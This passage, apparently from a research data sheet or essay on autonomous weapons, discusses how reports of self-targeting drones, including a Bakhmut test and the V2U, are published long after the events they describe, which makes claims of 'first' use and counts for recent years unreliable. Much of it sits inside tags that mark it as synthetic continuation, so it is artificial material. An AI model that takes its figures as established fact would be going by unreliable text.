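Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the New Scientist report on the Bakhmut test to 10 June 2026, though the test took place in 2023 or 2024. A table compiled on 9 June would have dated the earliest self-targeting drone in this war to February 2025, when, according to Kryzhanivska, observers first saw the V2U. One interview published the next day would have moved that date back by at least half a year.

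The Bakhmut test is unlikely to be the earliest case worldwide either. Boulanin and Verbruggen count six users of the original Harpy, and any of them could have sent one to hunt radars without announcing it. "First" in a headline therefore means the earliest disclosed case, so the sheet has separate fields for the event date and the publication date.

The delay also affects the most recent years in the record. If two years is a typical wait, new entries for 2025 and 2026 will keep arriving until 2028. A table made today will undercount those years, so a flat stretch at the end isn't yet evidence that machine authority has stopped growing.
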